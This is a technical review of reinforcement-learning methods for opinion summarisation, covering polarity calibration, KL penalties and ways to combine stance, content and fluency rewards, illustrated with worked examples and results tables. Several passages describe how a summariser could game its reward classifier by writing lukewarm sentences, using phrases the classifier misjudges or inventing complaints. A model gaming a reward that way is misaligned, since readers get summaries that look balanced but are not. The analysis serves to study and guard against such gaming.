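If training also differentiates the weighted charge, the share rises slightly, to about 15%, because the uneven weights act as a small bonus for emotional words. The remedy could therefore make summaries more emotional even if the reward had caused the neutral wording. Knowing which calculation the researchers' software performed would help to interpret the result.

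### What would settle the question?

The cleanest test would be to give every summary the same reward and keep the KL penalty. With no differences in reward to learn from, the policy should stay at the reference model if the penalty works, with a variance of about 0.210. If the summaries still became neutral, the fault would lie in the penalty or the software.

A second run could use the real reward with no penalty, followed by runs with a wide range of penalties, up to a very strong one. If the preference reward favours neutral wording, variance should be low without the penalty and return to 0.210 as the penalty grows. The researchers should also record the policy's actual KL divergence from the reference model in each run, which would expose a reversed label. To test the remedy, they could weaken the penalty on randomly chosen words that are as rare as the emotional ones. If variance rose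 just as much, the increase would not be due to the words' sentiment.

The results for all these runs should include the polarity distance between each summary and its source. Without it, a model that became more accurate about mixed opinions could look the same as one that had become bland.

### The penalty preserves the reference model's bias

A KL penalty can also affect stance in a simpler way than through neutral wording. It keeps the policy close to the reference model, and so to any bias that model has. In polarity calibration, the reference model would be the imitation-trained summariser, whose summary of the hiking boots contained only praise.

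Suppose it mentions the blisters in 10% of its summaries. A summary without them has a stance reward of −0.26, and one with them has −0.05, which are the values for Lei and colleagues' two summaries of these boots. The same formula as before, with stance as the only reward, gives the share of summaries that would mention blisters after training:

| $\beta$ | Share that mention blisters |
|---|---|
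| No training | 10% |
| 0.20 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 88% |

With a penalty of 0.20, three in four summaries would omit the complaint, even though including it earns a clearly higher stance reward. Lei and colleagues' objective has no KL penalty, so their stance reward was not offset in this way.

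## What happened when the three rewards were trained together?

Lei and colleagues (2024) trained a summariser on stance, content and fluency rewards together, and compared it with versions trained on fewer rewards. The summariser trained on all three matched the stance of its sources more closely than the imitation-trained model did, and its ROUGE scores fell only slightly. They used flan-T5-large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters and is small by current standards.

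### The two stages of training

In the first stage, flan-T5-large made ten passes through the training data, learning to imitate the human summaries. In the second, the model sampled its own summaries, and the three reward models scored each one. Lei and colleagues added the scores with fixed weights:

$$R(x,\hat y) = 1.0\,R_P(x,\hat y) + 0.5\,R_C(x,\hat y) + 0.2\,R_L(\hat y).$$

Here $R_P$ is the stance reward, $R_C$ the content reward and $R_L$ the fluency reward, and the total lies between −1 and 0.7.

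The software may have added a baseline or a KL penalty, though the equations include neither. The learning rate in the second stage was a tenth of the starting rate in the first. Small steps limit how far a policy can drift, which may have helped keep the language intact. Lei and colleagues don't report how long the second stage lasted.

### The reviews and the news articles

The product reviews come from AmaSum, which Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov built from four websites that publish professional product reviews (*Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, 2021). It contains 33,324 summaries, which have on average a 24-word verdict, 40 words of pros and 18 words of cons. Bražinskas and colleagues removed every product that lacked one of these parts. Customers liked most of the products, giving them an average of 4.32 stars out of 5.

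Besides reading customer reviews, the professionals did research online, asked expert users and tested products themselves. Their summaries can therefore mention faults that no customer reported, and a model that imitates them may learn to invent complaints. Bražinskas and colleagues had people check their summariser's output for 50 products against the reviews. The reviews fully supported 70% of the sentences about pros but only 38% of those about cons, and 32% of those about cons had no support. This is a serious risk for polarity calibration, because a summariser that is too positive can earn a higher stance reward by adding any complaint, real or invented.

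Lei and colleagues tested their models on 200 products, 50 each from electronics, home and kitchen, shoes, and sports and outdoors. They joined each product's reviews into one input. According to *Large-Scale and Multi-Perspective Opinion Summarization with Diverse Review Subsets* (2023), the combined reviews average 4,200 tokens, too long for most summarisers. Lei and colleagues give no input limit for flan-T5-large, so it is unclear whether the model processed all the reviews whose polarity it had to match.

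For political news, Lei and colleagues trained on 2,452 events and tested on 307, all from a dataset in *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022). Each event has three articles, from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet, and a neutral summary written by experts at AllSides.

This dataset is a poor test of proportionality because every source contains one article from each camp. If the classifier scores the left-leaning article close to 0 and the right-leaning one close to 1, the three articles will average between about 0.33 and 0.67, whatever the centre article scores. A summariser whose output always scored 0.5 would never miss that average by more than 0.17. A good result on this dataset shows that a model can stay near the middle, but not that it can follow a source where one side has more support.

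### What each reward changed

Lei and colleagues added the rewards one at a time on the product reviews. Lower RMSE and MAE mean a closer match to the source's polarity.

| Training | RMSE | MAE | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.2154 | 0.1782 | 29.23 | 5.64 | 17.19 |
| Stance | 0.1545 | 0.1247 | 25.24 | 4.70 | 15.71 |
| Stance and content | 0.1839 | 0.1547 | 28.13 | 5.22 | 16.68 |
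| Stance, content and fluency | 0.1824 | 0.1533 | 28.44 | 5.12 | 16.96 |

Training on stance alone lowered RMSE by 0.0609 and ROUGE-1 by 3.99 points. The full system lowered RMSE by 0.0330 and ROUGE-1 by 0.79 points, so it kept 54% of the improvement in stance with about a fifth of the loss in ROUGE-1. The trade-off looks less favourable on other measures. The full system kept 47% of the improvement in stance as measured by MAE, and it still had more than half of the loss in ROUGE-2.

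Nearly all of this exchange happened when the content reward was added. Adding the fluency reward lowered RMSE by 0.0015, raised ROUGE-1 by 0.31 and lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.10. Lei and colleagues conclude that all three rewards are essential, but these figures give little support for the fluency reward. Each is a single result with no estimate of how much repeated runs would vary, so changes this small could be noise. The comparison also lacks an automatic fluency score, the measure the fluency reward should have improved most.

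Because of the order in which they added the rewards, they never trained a model on stance and fluency without content. If the stance-only summaries' ROUGE scores fell partly because the summaries were badly written, a fluency reward might have recovered some of the loss without the content reward.

The content reward may have helped for a reason unrelated to content. The stance reward alone is never above zero. If the software, like the equations, had no baseline, almost every update made the sampled summary less probable, even when it matched its source well. Such updates move probability to other texts, some of them badly written. A constant added to every reward would not change the average gradient, but it can change how noisy the individual updates are.

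The other two rewards push the total above zero. A summary with a polarity distance of 0.18, a similarity of 0.6 and a grammaticality score of 0.9 would get $-0.18 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.30$, so the update would make it more probable. A simple control is to train on the stance reward plus a constant of about 0.5. If ROUGE recovered, the constant would have caused it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward would also largely remove the problem, and Bražinskas and colleagues used one to reduce noise when they trained their system to choose reviews.

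### Results on news and against other systems

On political news, the full system's RMSE was 15% lower than the imitation-trained model's, the same relative improvement as on reviews. ROUGE fell less than it did on reviews.

| Summaries | RMSE, reviews | ROUGE-1, reviews | RMSE, news | ROUGE-1, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.1794 | – | 0.1984 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.2005 | 23.06 | 0.2626 | 42.35 |
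| Imitation only | 0.2154 | 29.23 | 0.2162 | 43.83 |
| All three rewards | 0.1824 | 28.44 | 0.1834 | 43.68 |

ROUGE-L on news rose slightly, from 31.75 to 31.98. Lei and colleagues did not repeat the reward-by-reward comparison on news, so it isn't known whether the stance reward alone would have made these summaries worse, as it did the product summaries.

The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because Lei and colleagues gave it a one-line prompt to summarise the text, without mentioning balance or showing an example, while the flan-T5 models had learned the style of the human summaries. Both of the flan-T5 hiking-boot summaries begin "A good choice if you're looking for a waterproof hiking boot". Some of these models' ROUGE advantage over GPT-4 must come from stock phrases and format.

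Hercules, a 2023 system, is a more telling comparison on the reviews. Its extractive version, which builds a summary from sentences in the reviews, had an RMSE of 0.1888 and an MAE of 0.1556 without a stance reward. The full three-reward system's MAE was only 0.0023 lower, but its ROUGE-1 was much higher, at 28.44 compared with 22.89.

### Why did a model match the source better than people did?

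The stance-only model's RMSE on reviews was 0.1545, lower than the 0.1794 for human summaries. On news, the full system also came closer to the source than the experts did. These comparisons favour the models because the human writers weren't trying to match a polarity score. The product reviewers drew on their own tests, and the AllSides experts aimed for neutrality.

It is also suspicious, because a short summary has difficulty matching an average. Suppose 72% of the sentences in a product's reviews are positive, and someone draws five of them at random as a summary. Counting each sentence as simply positive or negative, the typical miss would be

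$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{5}} \approx 0.20.$$

The draw is fair, but its average error is larger than the stance-only model's. A model can legitimately beat the draw by carefully balancing praise and complaints. It can also game the score by writing lukewarm sentences that each get a middling score, or by using phrases that the classifier misjudges.

The spread of sentence scores within the summaries would help to tell these explanations apart, but Lei and colleagues don't report it. They also show no summaries from the stance-only model and left it out of the human evaluation, so the four-point drop in ROUGE-1 is the main clue to how its summaries changed.

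### The classifier that gave the reward also measured the result

Training rewarded a small polarity distance, so a lower distance shows that the optimisation worked. It is weaker evidence that readers would find the summaries more balanced.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in machine translation. They had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each text and used an automatic metric to choose one. When the metric was COMET, a neural network trained to estimate translation quality, the COMET score for English to Chinese rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but BLEU, which measures word overlap, fell from 44.46 to 40.21. BLEURT, another trained metric, fell slightly. In a further comparison with human ratings, COMET overrated the translations it had helped to choose.

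The inflation spread to metrics that correlate with the chosen one, so replacing the polarity classifier with a similar one would not fully solve the problem. A second classifier trained on the same Amazon reviews might misjudge the same phrases. However, Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they found milder effects when a metric was used only to select the training data. In that experiment, translation also improved on most other metrics. Lei and colleagues' improvement in stance is therefore probably real in part, but smaller than it appears from the RMSE.

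The classifier and a human reader disagreed about a summary of hiking boot reviews. The classifier gave the summary, produced by the extractive system QT, a score of 0.8291, only 0.11 above the reviews, but the reader judged it far more positive than the reviews. In the first sentence, the customer says good riddance to their old boots, and the other four sentences contain no complaint about the new pair. If the classifier scored the first sentence at about 0.15 and the others close to 1, the average would be 0.83. A policy could earn a stance reward in the same way, by criticising a different product.

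An independent measure of bias already existed for the news summaries. Lee and colleagues add up the emotional intensity of the positive and negative words in a summary, using a fixed word list and ignoring words that also occur in the expert's summary. When people chose the more biased of two summaries, this measure matched their choice 80% of the time. Lei and colleagues did not report this measure for their system.

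Lei and Huang (2025) returned to the same dataset in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, using the word-list measure and a new classifier that includes a centre class. They didn't include the 2024 system in their comparison, so it can't show whether the earlier improvement would hold up. The new classifier has an F1 of 80.19. Baly and colleagues reported the same figure for a classifier tested on familiar outlets, but that classifier did far worse on unfamiliar ones.

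### Following the source or just complaining more?

Even with a perfect classifier, a lower RMSE could come from two different changes. Let $d$ be a summary's polarity minus its source's. Then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{mean of } d)^2 + \text{variance of } d.$$

The mean error shows whether the summaries are too positive overall, and the variance shows how much the error differs between summaries. On the reviews, squared RMSE fell by 0.0131, from 0.0464 for the imitation-trained model to 0.0333 for the full system.

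If the imitation-trained summaries were too positive by 0.115 on average, making every summary less positive by that amount would account for the whole improvement. The model would not have become any better at distinguishing a product that divides its customers from one that nearly everybody likes. It could have learned to end more of its summaries with a complaint, which would often be right because every human summary in the dataset contains some cons.

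Lei and colleagues publish a scatter plot and judge that the new model's points are closer to the diagonal. They do not report the mean of $d$ or the correlation between source and summary polarity, which would show how much of the improvement came from a general change in tone. A more direct test would be to change the share of negative reviews in the input for one product and check whether the summary changes with it. DeYoung found that earlier summarisers responded too little to this kind of change.

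### Did the summaries keep their content?

Lei and colleagues used t-tests to compare the full system with the imitation-trained model. The difference in polarity distance was statistically significant at the 95% level and the difference in ROUGE was not, so they conclude that the content did not suffer. But a test can miss a real loss if the sample is too small.

For example, suppose the difference in ROUGE-1 between the two models' summaries varies across products with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 200 products, the standard error is 0.57, and the 95% confidence interval around the observed loss of 0.79 runs from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 1.9. This result would be compatible with no loss or with a loss more than twice the observed one. To show that content was preserved, Lei and colleagues would need to set a maximum acceptable loss and show that the interval excludes anything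 larger.

ROUGE is also an indirect measure of content here, because it compares the summary with the professional's summary rather than with the reviews. The professional summaries differ from the reviews by 0.14 in polarity on average. A model that matches the customers' polarity more closely may have to depart from the professional's wording, so some of the lost ROUGE could be a sign of success. The model could also invent a complaint without lowering its ROUGE score if the professional mentioned the same fault.

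Lei and Huang found that ROUGE and human judgements of content can rank systems differently. GPT-4 scored 42.36 on ROUGE-1, below the 45.14 scored by Lei and Huang's best system. Two graduate students then compared summaries of 50 news events with the original articles. They judged that GPT-4's summaries recovered the important content in 97% of cases, compared with 87% for Lei and Huang's system, and that 90% contained no invented content, compared with 84%.

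### The human ratings

In the 2024 study, four specialists in natural language processing rated product summaries from five systems. They rated each summary's polarity, meaning whether it was more positive or more negative than the reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also answered four yes-or-no questions about content and language. Lei and colleagues converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 1, where lower scores are better for polarity and higher scores are better for the other questions.

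| System | Polarity distance | Nothing invented | Not redundant | Fluent | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.425 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Imitation only | 0.450 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All three rewards | 0.350 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The full system did better in these ratings, which don't depend on the polarity classifier. The ratings also give no sign that it invented more complaints, which was the main danger with AmaSum. But there seem to be very few ratings.

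Lei and colleagues don't state the number of summaries, but the scores strongly suggest 20 ratings per system. All 20 yes-or-no averages for the five systems are multiples of 0.05, and all five polarity averages are multiples of 0.025. With 20 ratings, one yes-or-no answer would change an average by 1/20, and one point on the polarity scale, which has a maximum distance of 2, would change it by 1/40.

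If there were 20 ratings, the full system avoided invention in 19 cases and the imitation-trained model in 17. The counts for coherence are the same, and the fluency scores are tied. The improvement in polarity is four points out of 40. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance, and Lei and colleagues do not report how often the raters agreed.

The raters also still saw a mismatch in polarity in many of the calibrated summaries. Converted back to the original scale, where 1 means a little too positive or too negative, the average distance fell only from 0.9 to 0.7.

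### The hiking boots again

The best-documented case is a summary of reviews for a pair of hiking boots. The full system's summary had a polarity score of 0.7687, compared with 0.7225 for the reviews. This reduced the polarity distance from 0.26 to 0.05, and the human rating changed from "far more positive" to "very close".

The average fall over the 200 products was only 0.025, so either the change for most products must have been much smaller than in this example, or some summaries must have become worse.

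The new summary's only complaint is blisters, which are probably real because ChatGPT's summary also mentions them. But the full system left out the loose rubber, worn tread and failed stitching that ChatGPT's summary included, and a shopper might care more about boots falling apart than about blisters.

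## How can three scores be combined into one training signal?

Each training update makes a sampled summary more or less probable, so some rule has to turn its separate stance, content and fluency scores into one decision. Lei and colleagues added the scores with fixed weights. Other researchers multiply them, use only the lowest, or compute a separate update for each. These rules can favour different summaries even when the scores are the same.

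### Rules that produce a single number

Suppose a policy has written three summaries of the same reviews, and each score runs from 0 to 1. The stance match is 1 minus the polarity distance.

| Summary | Stance match $r_S$ | Content $r_C$ | Fluency $r_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A is accurate but badly written, B is mediocre throughout, and C matches the stance well but leaves out some of the content.

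The most common rule is the weighted sum:

$$R = w_S r_S + w_C r_C + w_F r_F.$$

A weighted sum trades the scores off against each other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in content makes up for a loss of 0.1 in fluency, whether the text was well written or barely readable. Summary A has the highest equal-weight sum, 2.25, because its other scores make up for its poor fluency.

A weighted sum can also fail to rank a reasonable compromise first. Suppose there are only two scores, and one summary gets 1.0 and 0.2, another gets 0.2 and 1.0, and a third gets 0.55 on both. No choice of weights that add up to 1 ranks the third summary first, because its total is always 0.55 and at least one of the other two always totals 0.60 or more.

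The product rule does put it first, with 0.30 against 0.20 for each of the others. For three scores the rule is

$$R = r_S\, r_C\, r_F.$$

When the scores are multiplied, the value of improving one depends on the other two. Raising A's fluency by 0.1 adds 0.086 to its product, while raising its content by 0.1 adds only 0.038. C has the highest product, at 0.371. However, a zero on any score makes the whole reward zero. If every summary in a batch scores zero on fluency, they all get zero reward, and the policy learns nothing from their differences in stance and content.

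Multiplying the scores also requires that none of them be negative. Lei and colleagues' stance reward runs from −1 to 0, so multiplying by it directly would penalise good content. A summary with a stance reward of −0.26 and perfect fluency would get −0.13 if its content score were 0.5, but −0.23 if its content score were 0.9. Using the stance match instead avoids this.

A weighted product gives each score an exponent:

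$$R = r_S^{\alpha}\, r_C^{\beta}\, r_F^{\gamma}.$$

The logarithm of a weighted product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the exponents fix how large a percentage rise in one score offsets a given percentage drop in another. They can also change the ranking, since squaring the content score puts A first and cubing the fluency score puts B first.

The minimum rule uses only the lowest score:

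$$R = \min(r_S, r_C, r_F).$$

B gets the highest reward, 0.70. Improving any score except the lowest doesn't raise the reward, so training concentrates on the weakest quality. Using the lowest score as the reward assumes that 0.6 is equally bad on every scale, which is doubtful for the scores in polarity calibration. Even an excellent summary might score only about 0.6 on Lei and colleagues' similarity scale, whereas the imitation-trained model already had an average stance match of 0.82. Content would therefore usually be the lowest score, and stance would rarely affect the reward.

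If A, B and C formed one group in GRPO, the rules would give these rewards, with the advantages in brackets:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 2.25 (1.07) | 2.10 (−1.34) | 2.20 (0.27) |
| Product | 0.342 (−0.74) | 0.343 (−0.67) | 0.371 (1.41) |
| Minimum | 0.40 (−1.34) | 0.70 (1.07) | 0.60 (0.27) |

Training with the sum would make the badly written summary A more likely, while either of the other rules would make it less likely.

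### The origin of the three-part sum

The sum of style, content and fluency rewards comes from style transfer. Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, trained a model to rewrite negative restaurant reviews as positive ones and the reverse, and to switch between informal and formal writing. They gave the model no pairs of matching texts to imitate, and instead scored its output with

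$$f = 1.0\,f_{\text{style}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{semantic}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{lm}}.$$

The style score is a classifier's probability that the text has the target style. The semantic score uses the word mover's distance, which applies the earth mover's distance to word vectors to measure how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other. The score is the negative of this distance divided by the length of the text. The fluency score is the average log probability that a language model assigns to each word.

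Gong and colleagues say they set the weights "heuristically". Lei and colleagues' reward has the same form and the same weights for stance and content, with a lower weight for fluency.

When the new system rewrote negative reviews as positive ones, the evaluation classifier labelled 98% of its output positive. Two older systems reached 84% and 99%, but the one with 99% kept much less of the meaning, scoring 0.783 for similarity compared with 0.868. The new system had the highest perplexity of the three, 119 against 103 and 99, even though only it had a fluency reward. Human raters gave its sentences an average of 5.51 out of 6 for fluency but did not rate the other systems.

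Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, also used a sum of rewards, to train a model that highlights passages in news articles. The sum combined rewards for answering questions correctly, overlapping with the human summary, fluency and length. The fluency reward subtracted one for each switch between selecting and skipping words, which discourages scattered fragments. They chose the weights by trying a grid of values on held-out articles.

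Researchers still combine rewards by adding them. For example, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sums a topic reward and a length reward before computing GRPO's advantages.

### Alternating rewards and separate updates

Researchers can also train on one score at a time instead of combining them into one number. Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between their two rewards, using one for each batch of articles. With three rewards, training would cycle through stance, content and fluency in that order. Among the example summaries, A would earn the highest reward in a content batch and B in a fluency batch.

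Alternating the rewards between batches relies on later batches to correct any damage from earlier ones. A stance batch can make the writing worse without any immediate penalty, because fluency isn't scored until the next fluency batch. If the steps are small, the updates over a full cycle add up to roughly the same change as training on an equal-weight sum of the three rewards.

Another option is to compute a gradient for each reward on the same batch. Let $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_F$ be the directions in which the model's parameters should move to raise stance, content and fluency. In the plain policy gradient, the weighted sum of the rewards has the gradient

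$$g = w_S g_S + w_C g_C + w_F g_F,$$

so adding rewards and adding gradients are the same thing. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes the problem with this: one gradient can contain a component that points against another, so an update for users' preferences can interfere with basic abilities such as accuracy.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing that component. Their method, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), treats two gradients as conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. If stance and content conflict, the stance gradient becomes

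$$g_S \leftarrow g_S - \frac{g_S \cdot g_C}{\lVert g_C \rVert^2}\, g_C.$$

The subtraction leaves only the part of $g_S$ perpendicular to $g_C$. PCGrad changes the content gradient in the same way, using the original stance gradient, and then adds the results. It doesn't change gradients that don't conflict.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with stance gradient $g_S = (4,-3)$ and content gradient $g_C = (0,1)$. A small step changes each reward in proportion to the dot product of the step and that reward's gradient. A step along the plain sum, $(4,-2)$, raises stance by 22 units and lowers content by 2. Projection turns the gradients into $(4,0)$ and $(0.48,0.64)$. A step along their sum, $(4.48,0.64)$, raises stance by only 16 but also raises content by 0.64.

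With two rewards, a small enough projected update lowers neither. When there are three, removing the stance gradient's conflict with fluency can create a new conflict with content. The result then depends on the order of the projections, which Yu and colleagues randomise in PCGrad. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad doesn't optimise a clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks.

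Adding the gradients is the correct way to improve the total, and Yu and colleagues expect conflicts between gradients to cause trouble mainly when one is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A large step can then help the dominant task less than expected and hurt the other task more.

### A direct comparison on summaries of bills

Most papers on multi-reward summarisation use one rule for combining scores and do not test others. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) compared four rules in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*. They used BART-large, a model with 406 million parameters, on BillSum, a collection of US congressional bills.

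Their rewards came from UniEval, an evaluation model that scores a summary by answering a question about each of four qualities, none of which is stance. The qualities are coherence (the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (the summary agrees with the source), fluency (the sentences read naturally) and relevance (the summary contains only important content).

Ryu and colleagues first trained the model by imitation, then used PPO with a KL penalty on 10,000 documents. They tried adding the four rewards, adding four separate losses, using the lowest score as the reward, and applying PCGrad to the four losses. UniEval then scored the results:

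| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Summed rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Summed losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Minimum | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| PCGrad | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

Summing the rewards raised three scores but nearly halved the fluency score, while the minimum rule and PCGrad raised all four. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a simple sum improves the qualities that are already strong and worsens the weak ones.

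But the sum of the four scores, which was the reward this training was supposed to raise, also fell, from 3.46 to 3.23. Trading fluency for larger gains on the other scores would have raised the total. The KL penalty can't explain the fall either, because it is zero for the starting model. It is more likely that the optimisation failed, and Ryu and colleagues warn that models can easily diverge in this kind of training.

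The KL penalty may have been too weak to prevent it. Four scores between 0 and 1 can add up to 4. If a single penalty was subtracted from that sum, it was a quarter as strong, relative to the reward, as under the minimum rule. When the losses were summed, each one included its own penalty, and fluency rose slightly. Training on the average of the four scores would be a simple test of this, because the average ranks summaries as the sum does but stays between 0 and 1.

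It is therefore fairer to compare the minimum rule and PCGrad with the summed losses. Their average is 0.008 higher than that of the summed losses, which is a small advantage at best, given standard deviations over three training runs of 0.006 for the minimum rule and 0.003 for PCGrad.

UniEval was used both to compute the rewards and to measure these results, so other measures matter. On the bills, QuestEval, a question-answering score, rose from 0.424 to 0.435 with the minimum rule and to 0.432 with PCGrad. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, where Ryu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BART, QuestEval fell from 0.594 to about 0.555 with both methods, even though the average UniEval score rose. UniEval's coherence score also fell slightly, so the news summaries did not improve on all four qualities as the bill summaries had.

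Three native English speakers with experience of government documents rated summaries of ten bills from 0 to 5:

| Training | Easy to understand | Agrees with source | Only important content | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Minimum | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.74 |
| PCGrad | 4.80 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

The raters clearly preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning. They did not see summaries from either summing method, so their ratings can't show that the minimum rule or PCGrad is better than a sum.

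Much of the change was in length. The average summary shrank from 73 words to 39 with the minimum rule and 37 with PCGrad, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.336 to 0.284 and 0.276, respectively. Ryu and colleagues argue that the shorter summaries keep the essential points, and the ratings support this claim. However, none of the four questions covered whether anything important was missing, and shortening a summary of reviews could remove the only complaint.

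### When the preferred text is worse on one score

Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, used almost the same three scores as Lei and colleagues, but multiplied them. Their style score is a classifier's probability that a text has the target style, and their meaning score is the cosine similarity between the original and the rewritten text. Like Lei and colleagues, they got their fluency score from a classifier trained on CoLA.

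One approach trains LLaMA-2-7B, an open model, on preference pairs using an algorithm related to DPO. For each text, the model writes ten versions in the target style. The version with the highest product of the three scores becomes the preferred one, and the version with the lowest becomes the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the model writes new versions and the process repeats.

The preferred version can still be worse on one score, which Liu and May call a reversed score. Among the three example summaries, C has the highest product and A the lowest, so C would be preferred to A. But C's content score is 0.60 and A's is 0.90, so this pair would teach the model to leave out content. Liu and May found that when a score was reversed in many pairs, that score got worse after training.

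Their remedy is a weighted product with exponents based on the number of reversals. All three exponents start at 1, and the method adjusts them in this order:

1. Raise the style exponent to the smallest whole number that gives style fewer reversals than meaning and fewer than fluency.
2. Raise the meaning exponent as far as possible while meaning still has more reversals than style.
3. Raise the fluency exponent as far as possible while fluency still has more reversals than both.

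The method recalculates the exponents in each round and caps them at 6. It protects style most and fluency least. It can't remove every reversal, because in any pair from A, B and C, the preferred one is worse on at least one score.

On a collection of 11 styles, including Shakespeare and tweets, the final model scored 0.746 for style, 0.801 for meaning and 0.801 for fluency. STEER, the best of the older systems, scored 0.654, 0.672 and 0.905. Liu and May also trained a version with the plain product. It did slightly better overall, which is unsurprising because the overall measure was the same product. However, its meaning score fell severely, and its three scores were far apart.

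The exponents helped little on a second dataset, where the task was to make text more or less formal. Liu and May explain that this task is easier, so the model often writes versions that are good on all three scores and reversals matter less.

Human raters confirmed that the new model was better than STEER on meaning (0.75 against 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1) but worse on fluency (0.80 against 0.92). Liu and May also noticed repetition and invented content in some outputs. The raters did not judge the plain-product version, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the benefit of the exponents.

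### Newer versions of the product

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, also used the four UniEval scores, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and GRPO. They considered PCGrad too computationally demanding for a model of this size because it needs a separate gradient for every reward and a projection for every pair. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does correct conflicting gradients in large language models. It limits the size of the correction, warning that the gradients are noisy and that the correction can shift too far towards the objective the user considers less important.

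Song and colleagues replaced the sum with a product of margins. For summary $i$ and score $k$, the margin is the distance above the worst score in the group, plus 0.1 to avoid zeros:

$$R_i = \prod_k \big(r_{i,k} - \min_j r_{j,k} + 0.1\big).$$

Each margin is also capped at 0.99. The product is the volume of a box with the margins as its sides, so they call the method hypervolume optimisation. They compared it with GRPO on an equal-weight sum:

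| Dataset | Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | None | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 |
| Bills | Sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Bills | Hypervolume | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 |
| News | None | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 |
| News | Sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 |
| News | Hypervolume | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 |

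Summing the rewards worked far better here than it had for Ryu and colleagues. Fluency rose by 0.09 on the bills and fell by only 0.01 on news, which is further evidence that summing them does not by itself destroy fluency. The hypervolume rule did even better on most scores.

Part of that improvement may come from a length reward. Song and colleagues added one because summaries became far too short when UniEval was the only reward, but they list its settings only for the hypervolume method. If the model trained on the sum had no length reward, the two models differed in more than how their scores were combined. UniEval again provided both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, and there were no human ratings.

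The hypervolume rule doesn't always favour balance. In a group of only A, B and C, the rewards are 0.0140, 0.0080 and 0.0123, so A wins despite being badly written. C has the lowest content score in the group and A has the lowest fluency score. Both scores become the same factor of 0.1, although C's 0.60 for content is much better than A's 0.40 for fluency. Adding a fourth summary that scores 0.30 on everything makes C the winner. The ranking of two summaries can therefore depend on which other summaries the policy wrote.

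*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains models to reason with fewer wasted steps, softens the product in another way. It multiplies factors of the form $1-\lambda_k q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of steps with fault $k$. Because $\lambda_k$ is less than 1, no single fault can reduce the reward to zero. Brevity also can't make up for poor reasoning, as it could if the scores were added.

The same idea would work for summaries if $q_k$ were 1 minus each score. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the rule ranks summaries almost as the equal-weight sum does, and when $\lambda$ is 1, it is the plain product. At $\lambda = 0.5$, A still beats C, by 0.648 to 0.644.

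### Can any rule protect all three scores?

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a formula for what one small update does to each score. If $R$ is the combined reward and $\eta$ the step size, the average of score $k$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\text{Cov}(r_k, R),$$

where the covariance is taken over the texts that the policy would write for the same input. A score rises if texts that do well on it also tend to have a high combined reward, and falls if they tend to have a low one.

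If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, the formula predicts these changes:

| Rule | Stance match | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Product | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Minimum | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Every rule lowers at least one score, which is unavoidable in this case. B has the worst stance match, so improving stance means moving probability from B to A or C. Both are less fluent than B, so fluency can rise only if probability also moves from A to C. But C has the lowest content score, so content would fall. The policy would have to write a better summary before it could learn to improve all three scores, so the number and variety of samples matter as much as the rule.

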